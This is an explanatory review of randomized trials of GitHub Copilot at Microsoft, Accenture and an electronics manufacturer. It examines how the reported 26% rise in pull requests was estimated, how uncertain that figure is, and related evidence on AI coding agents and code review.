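# Field experiments on AI coding assistants at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm

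## The three experiments and how many developers used the tool

Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer from the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue) gave randomly chosen software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggested code as they typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 4,867 developers. It estimated that those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks a week, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 10.3%.

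These three trials followed developers doing their ordinary jobs, whereas most earlier experiments on AI and productivity compared people with and without the tool on an artificial task. Mert Demirer, an MIT economist and co-author of the study, told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that software suits this kind of research because developers leave a clear record of most of what they produce, while the daily output of a manager or a salesperson is much harder to measure.

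### What Copilot did and what the companies counted

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, built Copilot with OpenAI on a model trained on public code. It opened a technical preview in June 2021 and released the tool to everyone in June 2022, about three months before the first trial. The 2022–2023 version was a form of autocomplete that ran inside the developer's code editor. Unlike later coding agents, it could not carry out a task on its own.

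Suppose a developer has to add a button that exports a report as a spreadsheet. The developer types a comment in plain English describing what the button should do, and Copilot proposes the next few lines of code, which the developer can accept, edit or ignore. Developers at Microsoft accepted about a quarter of the suggestions. Each small step of work the developer saves is called a commit. The developer also runs builds to check whether the code compiles, and the share that succeed is the build success rate. Once the button works, the developer submits the change as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review it. At Microsoft, the change must pass automated tests and be approved by at least one colleague before it merges into the main program.

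The study measures completed tasks by counting pull requests. Before the trial, developers in Microsoft's control group (those who had to wait for Copilot) averaged 0.86 pull requests, 9.4 commits and 7.8 builds a week, or about eleven commits per pull request. The manufacturer's developers averaged 0.73 pull requests a week, and Accenture's averaged 0.13, or about one every eight weeks. In the paper's online appendix, Cui and colleagues say Accenture's rate is low because its developers change a client's live code, and every change has to pass several rounds of review.

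### Three trials, three designs

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022 – April 2023 | July – December 2023 | September – October 2023 |
| Developers in the trial | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Unit of random assignment | Individuals and whole teams | Individuals | Whole teams |
| Encouragement | Email | Email, training, nudges from managers | None beyond the invitation |
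| Comparison | Invited group against control group | Invited group against control group | Teams invited early against teams invited later |

The Microsoft experiment, which started first, had 1,746 participants, who worked mainly in the United States and ranged from entry-level developers to managers. A lottery gave 50.4% of them access to Copilot. It assigned 616 people individually and the other 1,130 by team, so everyone on a team got the same result. Teams averaged 6.2 people. An email told those selected that they could sign up and described Copilot as a tool for raising productivity. They received no instructions about how to work, and the control group was told nothing.

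The trial ended sooner than Microsoft had planned. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months into the trial, and as word of AI coding tools spread, developers in the control group began asking for Copilot. Some of their teams were building AI products. Microsoft gave the control group access in April 2023.

Accenture's trial began in the last week of July 2023 in several of its Southeast Asian offices, after an earlier attempt that spring failed because of layoffs. The firm gave access to 61.3% of 320 developers and promoted the tool much more than Microsoft had. Besides sending the email, it offered a voluntary online session on how to install and use Copilot and asked managers to encourage their teams to try it. The control group got access in December.

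At the manufacturer, everyone got an invitation within about six weeks and only the order was random, so there was no control group in the usual sense. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), the study's entry in a public registry of trials, lists 432 teams split about evenly over six weekly waves. Researchers can therefore only compare teams that already had access with teams still waiting for it, and no team waited more than about six weeks longer than another. Cui and colleagues attribute this design to ordinary office politics. Whoever coordinated a trial had to persuade managers to hold back a tool their staff might want, and how long managers would accept this varied by firm.

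The headline count of 4,867 developers excludes some of the original participants. Of Microsoft's 1,746 participants, 208 were not software developers, 16 moved to another part of the organisation and one had used Copilot before the trial began, which leaves 1,521. Accenture's data covered 369 people, of whom 49 had no recorded output and four left the company, leaving 316. The manufacturer's count is 3,030 after removing 24 people who started using Copilot before they were invited. Removing people after random assignment can bias a comparison if the treatment affects who drops out. That is not much of a worry here, because few people left, moved or started early, and most of those removed should not have been in the sample.

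Random assignment should produce groups that are similar at the start, and at all three companies the groups were similar in pull requests. The paper's checks show two notable gaps on other measures. Accenture's invited developers had been making 3.64 commits a week before the trial, about 40% more than the control group's 2.56. At Microsoft, 61% of the invited group held junior positions, against 55% of the control group. Chance could explain both gaps, but if the paper's eleven comparisons were independent, chance would produce two or more gaps this unlikely only about one time in 25.

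The gap in commits matters less than its size suggests, because Cui and colleagues compare each developer's weeks with the same developer's other weeks. This removes constant differences between people, but not differences in trend. Microsoft's records of job level go back only to 1 March 2023, six months into the trial, so the gap in seniority does not strictly show how the two groups differed at the start.

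### Who ran the trials, and how the study reached print

The companies designed and ran the experiments to decide whether, and how widely, to adopt Copilot. Demirer stressed to Walsh that the researchers only analysed the data. But the separation was incomplete, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so sells Copilot, was involved in both the trials and the analysis. Two of the six authors, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, work at Microsoft, and according to the online appendix, Accenture and the manufacturer also ran their trials in collaboration with the company. Demirer was once a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, as MIT Sloan's *Mert Demirer* page notes. The paper discloses its authors' affiliations, and the only outside funding it acknowledges came from MIT.

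Peng registered this study on 7 October 2024, ten months after the last trial ended. Registering a trial in advance commits researchers to a main outcome before they can see which outcome looks best. The entry lists pull requests, commits, builds, the build success rate, accepted suggestions and take-up as primary outcomes, without ranking them. Cui and colleagues explain that they did not register beforehand because the companies ran the experiments and the researchers came in only to analyse the data. That is a fair reason, but it leaves no dated plan showing that pull requests were always going to be the main result. Pull requests are the natural choice because they are the closest of these measures to finished work, and a sceptic has to weigh that against the missing plan.

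Some results were already public by the time of the registration. A first version, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, appeared in the collection *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI* on 27 March 2024, according to the reference list of *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). A working paper with the present title followed and was revised in June 2025.

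*Management Science* published the final article online in 2026. The exact date is unclear, but the article's references include a web page that the authors consulted on 20 January 2026, so the final text is later than that. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (June 2026) still cited the article as forthcoming, while *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (September 2026) listed it as published ahead of print. The estimate of 26% and its standard error did not change between the 2025 version and the journal version, but the abstract gained a caution that "results vary across experiments". The journal now also offers replication files, so outsiders can check the calculations.

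### From invitation to use

Many developers who could have used Copilot did not, at least for a long while. In the study, take-up is the share of developers who have used the tool at least once. This measure is generous because it includes people who tried Copilot for an afternoon and never opened it again. For the early months at Microsoft, where detailed usage data are missing, it also includes anyone who signed up.

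Only 8.5% of the developers invited to Microsoft's trial signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues suspect that many had overlooked the email. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, more than five months into the trial, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. The control group then got access and adopted the tool quickly.

For most of the trial, then, most of the invited group worked without Copilot, as the control group did, and the two groups differed sharply for only a few weeks. The number of weeks depends on which end date one uses. The control group gained access in April 2023 according to the paper's main text, but in March according to a note in the appendix, and the analyses meant to give a clean comparison stop after 29 weeks, in late March. This discrepancy in dates may also be why the paper gives the control group's wait as eight months and Walsh gives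 it as seven.

Some of the gap remained in January 2024, when 75.6% of the originally invited developers had used Copilot at some point, against 64.0% of the former control group. The analysis also uses this difference. Ten people in Microsoft's control group and one in Accenture's got the tool early, and the authors kept them in the analysis.

Accenture's developers took up Copilot faster. Within one to two months, take-up among those invited had passed 60% and levelled off, so for most of the autumn of 2023 a majority of the invited group had tried Copilot and almost nobody in the other group had. This is by far the best contrast of the three for measuring an effect, but it covers only 316 people. The manufacturer had nearly ten times as many developers but invited them only weeks apart. Take-up there rose steadily while the invitations went out and then flattened. None of the trials combined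 a large group with a long, wide gap in use, which is a large part of why the 26% estimate has such a wide margin of error.

Training sessions and encouragement from managers probably helped Accenture's developers start quickly. When the firm's control group got access in December 2023, only 24.4% had tried Copilot by the following April, against 69.4% of the group invited first. But Microsoft's control group received no announcement from the study even when access opened, and 64% of them had still started using Copilot within about nine months. Cui and colleagues also suggest that some Accenture developers may have tried the tool mainly to satisfy their managers, while the Microsoft developers who signed up were the ones who expected to gain from it.

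The authors report that about 30–40% of developers across the three companies never tried Copilot. This seems odd, since the tool plugged into software they already had open and needed no other investment. The authors point to personal preferences and doubts about quality, and cite psychological research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. That research better explains why someone would give up on Copilot after trying it than why someone would never try it, unless they got a bad impression from colleagues or another tool.

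Other explanations seem at least as likely. Some people may have missed the email, and the Microsoft sample included managers, who tend to write less code and so had less use for the tool. The researchers acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence about motives, and the usage logs don't show whether a developer distrusted Copilot or never noticed the offer. In the interview with Walsh, Demirer advised companies to expect full adoption to take a long time. The Microsoft figures support that advice. They also suggest that the share of holdouts depends a good deal on when it is measured, since it had fallen to about a quarter of the developers originally invited by January 2024, sixteen months after the first email.

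## How the 26% figure is calculated and how certain it is

Many developers ignored Copilot. Comparing their output with that of developers who used it would not isolate the tool's effect, because developers chose whether to use it. Someone in the middle of a big coding project has more reason to try an autocomplete tool than a manager who writes a few lines a month, and would submit more pull requests even without it.

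The lottery avoids this problem because chance alone decided who received the offer. The fair comparison is therefore between everyone the company invited and everyone it didn't, whether or not they used Copilot. This comparison measures the effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. Cui and colleagues found that the offer raised pull requests by 3.91% in the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, with a standard error of 3.83.

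### From the offer to the effect on users

That average includes many people who never opened Copilot. If the email had no effect on those who ignored it, the whole increase must have come from the developers who used the tool because they were invited. Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use between the two groups gives the effect on those developers (the local average treatment effect). The random offer is called an instrument.

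For the same 29 weeks, Cui and colleagues estimate the effect on users at 22.19%. Dividing 3.91 by 22.19 gives 0.176, so the share of developers who had started using Copilot must have averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the invited group over the period. Take-up reached 44.2% by the end, but much of it came in the last few weeks.

Dividing by 0.176 makes both the effect and its standard error more than five times larger, with the standard error rising from 3.83 to 22.02. Both estimates are about one standard error from zero, so neither is clear evidence of an effect. At Accenture, where the gap in use averaged about 50 percentage points, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 9.41% (standard error 9.65), which implies an effect on users of 18.65% (18.96).

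For the two companies combined, the estimated effect of offering Copilot is 4.66% (3.56). This figure measures what a company gained in the early months by making Copilot available. The 26% figure applies only to developers who used the tool, although Walsh writes that access to Copilot increased output by that amount.

The division depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is that the offer affected output only through the use of Copilot. This is easy to accept at Microsoft, where the offer was an email. It is harder to accept at Accenture, where managers also encouraged their staff, and the attention may have led some people to work harder. Another assumption is that one developer's use of Copilot did not affect anyone else's output. But a developer who codes faster creates more work for the colleagues who review the code. If that work falls equally on invited and uninvited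 colleagues, the comparison leaves it out and overstates the gain to the company.

### The regression

The published estimates follow the same logic but use a regression to remove some of the noise:

y_it = βD_it + μ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i completed in week t. D_it is 0 until the developer first uses Copilot and 1 from then on. μ_i accounts for constant traits of a developer, such as skill, γ_t accounts for anything that affects everyone in a given week, such as a holiday, and ε_it is the remaining variation. The coefficient of interest, β, is the change in weekly pull requests after a developer starts using Copilot.

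Fitting this equation directly could bias the estimate, because developers chose when to start using Copilot. Cui and colleagues therefore estimate the equation in two stages. The first stage predicts D_it from the random assignment, using an instrument Z_it that equals 1 for invited developers once the trial has begun. The second stage relates pull requests to that prediction. If a developer started using Copilot because of a new project, the project does not affect the prediction and so does not bias the estimate. At the manufacturer, the instrument is the date of a team's invitation.

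The percentage is β divided by the control group's average before the trial. Economists often use logarithms to get percentages, but the logarithm of zero is undefined and most weeks in these data have no pull requests. Because D_it stays at 1 for people who tried Copilot and then stopped using it, the estimates may understate what steady users gained.

### Why some weeks count more than others

Once the control groups also had access to Copilot, the original random assignment predicted less and less well who was using it. Dropping the later weeks would still have discarded information, because take-up at Microsoft remained higher in the invited group. The paper's preferred method, the weighted estimate, keeps all the weeks and weights each one by that week's gap in take-up between the groups.

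Weeks before anyone used Copilot get no weight, but they are needed to establish each developer's normal output. The researchers therefore first remove the developer and week averages, counting every week equally, and only then apply the weights.

*Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation* (Coussens and Spiess, 2021), on which the approach builds, gives more weight to people whose behaviour the offer was likely to change. In the simplest case it analyses, the information in a trial is proportional to the square of the gap in use between people who were invited and people who weren't. By that rule, Microsoft's 1,521 developers, with an average gap of 18 percentage points, provide about as much information as 47 would if everyone invited used Copilot and nobody else did. Accenture's 316 developers, with a 50-point gap, provide about as much as 80 would. It therefore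 makes sense to concentrate on the weeks when the gap was widest.

The table gives Cui and colleagues' estimates for pull requests, with standard errors in brackets. The last row is a non-experimental comparison, discussed below.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer, early weeks | 3.91% (3.83) | 9.41% (9.65) | Not reported | 4.66% (3.56) |
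| Effect on users, unweighted | 10.53% (24.82) | 15.97% (21.26) | 54.03% (42.63) | 18.73% (15.1) |
| Effect on users, weighted | 27.38% (12.88) | 17.94% (18.72) | 54.03% (42.63) | 26.08% (10.3) |
| Before-and-after estimate | 7.63% (2.49) | 52.65% (9.46) | 1.70% (2.47) | 6.24% (1.72) |

Weighting has the largest effect at Microsoft, where it raises the estimate from about 11% to 27% and nearly halves the standard error. It makes little difference at Accenture and none at the manufacturer. Without weighting, the pooled estimate is 18.73% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11% to 48%, so the study would have had no statistically significant result for pull requests.

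If Copilot's effect was the same every week, weighting only reduces noise, and the two Microsoft estimates differ by chance. That is quite possible, because the estimates are 17 points apart and, on this assumption, the standard error of their difference is roughly 21 points. If the effect changed over time, the two methods measure different things. Coussens and Spiess make the equivalent point about effects that vary between people, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge it for effects that vary between weeks.

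The weighted estimate depends heavily on data from March 2023, just after Microsoft's reminder emails, when many users had only recently started. Early enthusiasm may have raised the estimate, or inexperience with the tool may have lowered it. To check, the authors estimated the effect separately for the first three months of use and for later months. The results were 32.39% (18.39) and 31.51% (22.17), which are similar but too noisy to rule out a large change in either direction.

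### Combining the three companies

To get a single number, Cui and colleagues average the three weighted estimates, counting each in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

- Microsoft: 1 / 12.88² = 0.00603, or 64% of the total
- Accenture: 1 / 18.72² = 0.00285, or 30%
- Manufacturer: 1 / 42.63² = 0.00055, or 6%

The pooled estimate is 0.639 × 27.38 + 0.303 × 17.94 + 0.058 × 54.03 = 26.1%. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed precisions, or 1/√0.00943 = 10.3 percentage points.

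The manufacturer has 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and leaving it out would lower the estimate only to 24.3%. Its weight is low because its result is imprecise. Its teams got access within weeks of each other, and because it randomised whole teams, its 3,030 developers are statistically more like 432 units. Weighting by headcount instead would give an estimate of 43%, but with a standard error of 27 percentage points. Precision weighting is clearly the better choice, though it means that the study's total of 4,867 developers makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

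The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of 26.08%. Developers at Microsoft started from 0.86 pull requests a week, so the 27% increase estimated for that company alone amounts to one extra pull request about every four weeks. At the same starting rate, the bottom of the pooled interval would mean one extra every 20 weeks, and the top would mean one every two and a half weeks.

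The three company estimates differ widely, but they are too imprecise to be strong evidence that Copilot's effect varied between companies. If the effect were the same at all three, chance would still produce a spread at least this wide about 73% of the time. Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically significant by itself.

Much of the noise comes from how unevenly developers complete pull requests. They completed none in 63% of weeks at Microsoft, 66% at the manufacturer and 87% at Accenture. But one developer at Microsoft recorded 892 in a single week and one at the manufacturer recorded 876, presumably using automated scripts. With this much variation, an extra pull request every month or so is hard to detect.

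The study's other measures of activity, available only for Microsoft and Accenture, do not resolve the uncertainty about the 26% figure. The pooled weighted estimate for commits is 13.55% (10.0), which is not statistically significant. The estimate for builds is 38.38% (12.55), the strongest of the pooled results, but more than half of it comes from Accenture, which has only 22% of the weight in the average but an estimated increase of 92.40% (26.78). The estimate for builds at Microsoft alone is 23.19% (14.20).

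### The abandoned Accenture trial

The 26% figure excludes Accenture's failed first trial, which began in April 2023 and ended after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Anghel reported in *Accenture to cut 19,000 jobs in a major escalation of downsizing* (2023) that Accenture announced the cuts on 23 March and planned to spread them over 18 months. Cui and colleagues incorrectly write that the firm laid off 19,000 people in April.

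The layoffs hit the invited group and the control group about equally, so they did not by themselves invalidate the comparison among the 204 developers who remained. Missing data was a bigger problem. Microsoft considered the trial over and did not log all Copilot use, so there is no record of use in the control group before October 2023. The paper assumes that nobody in that group used Copilot before then, which gives an estimated effect on users of −39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78.

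The authors describe this treatment as conservative because up to 10% of the control group may have been using Copilot earlier. Overlooking those users exaggerates the gap in use, and dividing by too large a gap pulls an estimate towards zero. Correcting the gap would therefore move a negative estimate further below zero. It would also make the estimate less precise, so the estimate would count for less in a pooled average.

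Including this trial lowers the pooled estimate for pull requests to 21.34% (standard error 9.92), with a confidence interval from about 2% to 41%. The researchers say their preferred figure "does not change much", which is fair, although the lower end of the interval is now close to zero. The two Accenture trials combined give an estimate of only 6%, with a standard error of 17. The trial's data were flawed enough to justify leaving them out of the main result, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting the trial anyway. They explain that they analysed it because it was the only one with a negative estimate.

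### The before-and-after estimate

Cui and colleagues also report a more traditional comparison that does not rely on random assignment. It compares the change in developers' output after they started using Copilot with the change among developers who had not started at the time. The pooled estimate is 6.24%, with a standard error of 1.72 percentage points. This estimate is far more precise than the experimental one, but less than a quarter of its size.

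The authors trust the non-experimental estimate less, because it is valid only if the developers who started using Copilot would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else. The Accenture result is a reason for suspicion, since it is 52.65% in the main version but 22.54% with a Poisson model, which is designed for counts. The usual worry about such comparisons is that keen, busy developers sign up first, which would make the estimate too high, but at Microsoft it is much lower than the experimental estimate.

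The authors suggest that the two pooled figures may differ because the developers who responded to the invitation stood to gain more than the average user. The experimental estimate may also have come out high by chance. The figures are barely compatible, since 6.24% is at the very bottom of the experimental estimate's confidence interval.

### How the estimate changed

The March 2024 preview, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture. It reported that pull requests rose by 12.92% to 21.83% at Microsoft and by 7.51% to 8.69% at Accenture, depending on the method. The results were statistically significant only with weighting. GitHub also publicised the 8.69% figure for Accenture, as DevClass reported in *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024).

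In October of that year, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in slides also titled *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, added the manufacturer and reported a pooled increase of 30.66% (14.42). This was a simple average of the three companies' results, 31.87%, 8.69% and 51.42%. The later paper's precision weights would have given about 11%, because Accenture's estimate then had a standard error of only 4.37 and would have received most of the weight.

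In the 2025 version, Accenture's standard error is 18.72, more than four times as large as in the earlier version, although the number of developers hardly changed. The paper does not explain the increase. The larger error is more plausible for a few hundred people who rarely submit pull requests. Because the trials are weighted by precision, which is the standard way to combine them, the 26% figure depends a good deal on how uncertain the Accenture result is.

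### The case for 26%, and for caution

The authors make a reasonable case for their preferred estimate. Random assignment deals with the differences between users and non-users that undermine simpler comparisons, and weighting by week avoids an arbitrary choice of when to end the measurement. They also argue that managers should care more about the effect on users than the effect of the offer, because take-up has grown since the trials. For a company that pays only for actual use, the effect on users is the relevant figure regardless of take-up.

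The main reason for caution is that the trials could reliably detect only a large effect. Cui and colleagues left the registry field for the smallest effect the study was designed to find blank. With a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, the true effect would have to be about 29% for the study to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. When noisy studies find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it, because only a high estimate can be statistically significant. If the true effect were 10%, a study this noisy would find a significant increase about one time in six, and those significant estimates would average about 26%.

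The trials give better evidence that Copilot helped its users than that it helped them by close to a quarter, though this doesn't mean that the true effect is 10%.

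## What pull requests, commits and builds show, and which developers gained

The 26% figure is an increase in the number of pull requests, which can rise without developers getting more work done. For example, someone adding an export button could submit the button and the code behind it as one pull request or two. Commits are even easier to split. The number of builds can also rise because developers who are unsure about a Copilot suggestion may accept it and compile the program to see whether it works.

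Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests probably stay about the same size within an organisation, because norms and conventions shape what goes into them. They also report percentage changes to account for differences between companies, since a typical pull request at Accenture differs from one at Microsoft. But Copilot could still have changed how its users divided up their work, which would make the invited group's pull requests smaller while the control group's stayed the same.

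At Microsoft, pull requests rose by an estimated 27.38% and commits by 18.32%, which would mean that commits per pull request fell from about eleven to about ten. Slightly smaller pull requests could explain this, but the estimates are far too noisy for such a small gap to mean much. The number of files changed in each pull request would be a better guide to size. The researchers had that number for Microsoft and used it to adjust one of their quality measures, but they do not report whether it changed.

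### Code quality

The researchers did not have the companies' code, so for Microsoft they looked at how colleagues responded to it. On average, 60% of a pull request's reviewers approved it. Using Copilot raised this approval rate by 9.88% (standard error 3.28), or about six percentage points. The increase remains statistically significant after correcting for testing six measures.

None of the other five showed a clear change. Reviewer comments rose by 22.65% (28.07), merge conflicts (clashes with a colleague's changes) rose by 7.52% (50.16), and the time from submission to merge fell by 7.02% (25.27). With standard errors this large, the trial could easily have missed a serious decline in quality. The 95% confidence interval for comments, for example, runs from a fall of 32% to a rise of 78%.

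The rise in approvals is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether pull requests became smaller, because reviewers probably approve small changes more readily than big ones. Only 37% of pull requests had any recorded approver, although Microsoft requires at least one approval before a change merges, and Cui and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Many of the counted pull requests may never have merged, or the records may be missing some approvals.

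Using Copilot lowered the build success rate at Accenture by 17.40% (standard error 7.12), while at Microsoft the rate fell by only 1.34% (4.23). Cui and colleagues see the Accenture result as weak evidence that developers were doing more trial and error.

GitHub described the same trial very differently. In GitHub's *Research*, a 2024 post about Accenture, the company reported 84% more successful builds and took this as a sign of higher quality. But the number of successful builds can rise while the share that succeed falls, if developers run enough extra builds. Cui and colleagues' estimates imply roughly the following for 100 Accenture developers in a week, taking the control group's averages before the trial as the starting point:

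| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 96 | 185 |
| Successful builds | 49 | 78 |
| Failed builds | 47 | 107 |
| Build success rate | 51% | 42% |

Successful builds rise by 59% in this example, but failed builds more than double. The example does not reproduce GitHub's 84%, which came from an earlier analysis, but it shows why readers can learn little about quality from that figure without knowing the total number of builds.

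GitHub also reported a 15% increase in the share of pull requests that merged. This is better evidence because it reflects what reviewers accepted, although the post gives no margin of error and Cui and colleagues do not report the measure for Accenture. More failed builds don't necessarily mean worse software, because a build usually fails before anyone else sees the code, and letting the compiler find mistakes can be a sensible way to work. Neither source reports how many bugs turned up after the code was in use.

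### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which shares two authors with the study, examines how much extra code ends up in finished software. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Because the tools were not randomly assigned, the researchers paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not. They used the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected.

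The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with standard errors in brackets. "Autocomplete" means the 2022 version of Copilot, and "agents" means tools such as Claude Code that write and edit code while the developer supervises.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% (17.6) | 741% (19.2) |
| Files changed | 51% (4.5) | 187% (4.3) |
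| Commits | 36% (2.9) | 109% (2.7) |
| Pull requests | 11% (2.7) | 65% (2.3) |
| Projects worked on | 14% (1.7) | 26% (1.0) |
| Releases | 10% (4.1) | 20% (2.6) |

A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number, so it is the closest of these measures to usable software. With autocomplete, releases and pull requests rose by almost the same amount. This supports Cui and colleagues' choice of pull requests as their main measure, since commits or lines of code would have exaggerated the gain in finished software. With agents, pull requests are a much less accurate measure of that gain, because they rose three times as much as releases.

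Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as deciding what to include or reviewing a change. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the human work stays the same, output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. They correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files; the measured increase was 51%. Putting the predicted growth in files, a factor of 1.54, back into the formula gives 30% more commits. Repeating the step eventually gives 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%. The fit is worst for pull requests, where the formula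 predicts a 19% increase and the measured increase was 11%.

Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. Agents raised it by 187%, which suggests that they also take over some of the work at later stages. The authors call the model highly stylised, and fitting two parameters to five results is a weak test. But the basic idea, that more code helps little if nobody has time to check it, seems right.

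They also address the worry that AI led developers to split their work into smaller commits and pull requests. If it did, those counts would be too high, and the true drop in the effect between writing code and submitting it would be even steeper than the measured one. They add that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption. The first argument supports the pattern of shrinking effects, but it doesn't show that the pull-request count is accurate. The second is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, agents tend to write wordier code, so a commit could contain as many lines as before and still represent less work.

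A bigger concern is that people tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits were still 14% higher 21 to 30 weeks after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and 23% higher after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. The researchers regard the lasting effect of GitHub Pro as zero, and Docker may make people more productive. The 109% rise for agents is far above both figures, but the 36% rise for autocomplete is closer to them, so a good part of it could reflect busy periods.

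Demirer and colleagues present the company trials as support for their autocomplete estimate, but this compares a 36% increase in commits in their GitHub study with a 26% increase in pull requests in the trials. The match is weaker when the measure is the same. Commits rose 36% in the GitHub study and 13.55% in the trials, while pull requests rose 11% in the GitHub study and 26% in the trials. The two studies also average differently. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average of their individual gains is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. The GitHub study averages individual gains, which gives occasional contributors much more influence.

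The researchers also checked whether more software was reaching the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many things besides coding tools affect app stores, so this evidence is only suggestive, but there is little sign of a large gain for users.

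Public GitHub projects differ from the private work measured at the three companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer to that setting, with records from 718 firms that use the same engineering analytics platform. It compares firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Pull requests rose by 5% after firms adopted coding assistants, but the increase was not statistically significant. It is close to the 4.66% increase from offering developers the tool in the trials, an average that includes people who never used it.

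Agents raised pull requests by 23%, but Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of issues resolved, meaning tasks whose code had gone into use. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether the issues had become bigger, they used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

They trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Microsoft's reviewers showed no such strain in the Copilot trial, but Copilot produced far less code, and the trial's estimates were too noisy to detect a modest slowdown. A company that adopts agents should probably expect to spend more time on review, and a rise in pull requests will be weak evidence that it is delivering more.

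### New and experienced developers

Only Microsoft supplied data on developers' length of service and seniority. Cui and colleagues split the sample separately by length of service, job level and number of pull requests before the trial. They split length of service at the median, which they report only as between two and four years. The table shows the weighted estimates of Copilot's effect on users. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed if Copilot helped both equally.

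| | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short / long tenure | 39% / 13% (p = 0.21) | 27% / 8% (p = 0.28) | 35% / 9% (p = 0.26) |
| Junior / senior | 40% / 7% (p = 0.13) | 21% / 16% (p = 0.77) | 29% / 13% (p = 0.47) |
| Low / high prior output | 33% / 24% (p = 0.65) | 28% / 14% (p = 0.38) | 30% / 18% (p = 0.55) |

All nine comparisons favour the newer, more junior or less productive group, but none is statistically significant. The comparisons also overlap heavily, because many junior developers are recent hires and anyone who submits more pull requests will usually make more commits and builds. Together they are much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be. The abstract says that less experienced developers had "greater productivity gains", which is too strong for these results.

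Splitting the sample into quarters does little to clarify which developers gained most. Pull requests rose by 59% among the newest quarter of developers and fell by 5% among the longest-serving. There was no steady pattern by prior output, with increases of 15%, 53%, 31% and 18% from the lowest quarter to the highest.

The effect of the invitation differs much more clearly between groups of developers. The invitation raised pull requests by 15% among short-tenure developers and lowered them by 5% among long-tenure ones, a gap with a p-value below 0.005. The effect was 13% for juniors and −8% for seniors, and 11% for developers with low prior output and −3% for those with high prior output.

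These figures reflect both how many developers took up Copilot and how much it helped them, as Cui and colleagues warn. Suppose the tool raised every user's output by 30%. If the invitation led 40% of newer developers to use it but only 10% of long-serving ones, the offer would raise average output by 12% in the first group and 3% in the second.

Low take-up can shrink a benefit but can't turn it into a loss, so the −5% estimate needs another explanation. Copilot may have slowed long-serving developers down, perhaps by distracting them with suggestions they didn't need. But the small p-value applies to the gap between the two groups, and doesn't show that the effect on long-serving developers was negative. In a closely related analysis, Cui and colleagues found that the errors in the two groups' estimates were highly correlated, so when one is too low, the other usually is too. If an error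 lowered both estimates by five points, the gap would stay the same, but a true effect of zero on long-serving developers would appear as −5%.

The groups' output may also have followed different trends even without Copilot. New hires tend to produce more as they learn a company's code, while long-serving staff may take on other duties. Cui and colleagues describe one regression in which Copilot's effect can differ between groups, but they don't mention separate weekly averages for each group. If both groups shared the same averages, the estimated effects of Copilot would include the new hires' normal improvement and any slowdown among long-serving staff. The split by prior output would have a similar problem, because people who had an unusually quiet period tend to produce more afterward.

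The estimated effect on long-tenure users is also unstable. It is 13% with weighting and −18% without it, so it does not support a claim that Copilot helped or harmed experienced developers.

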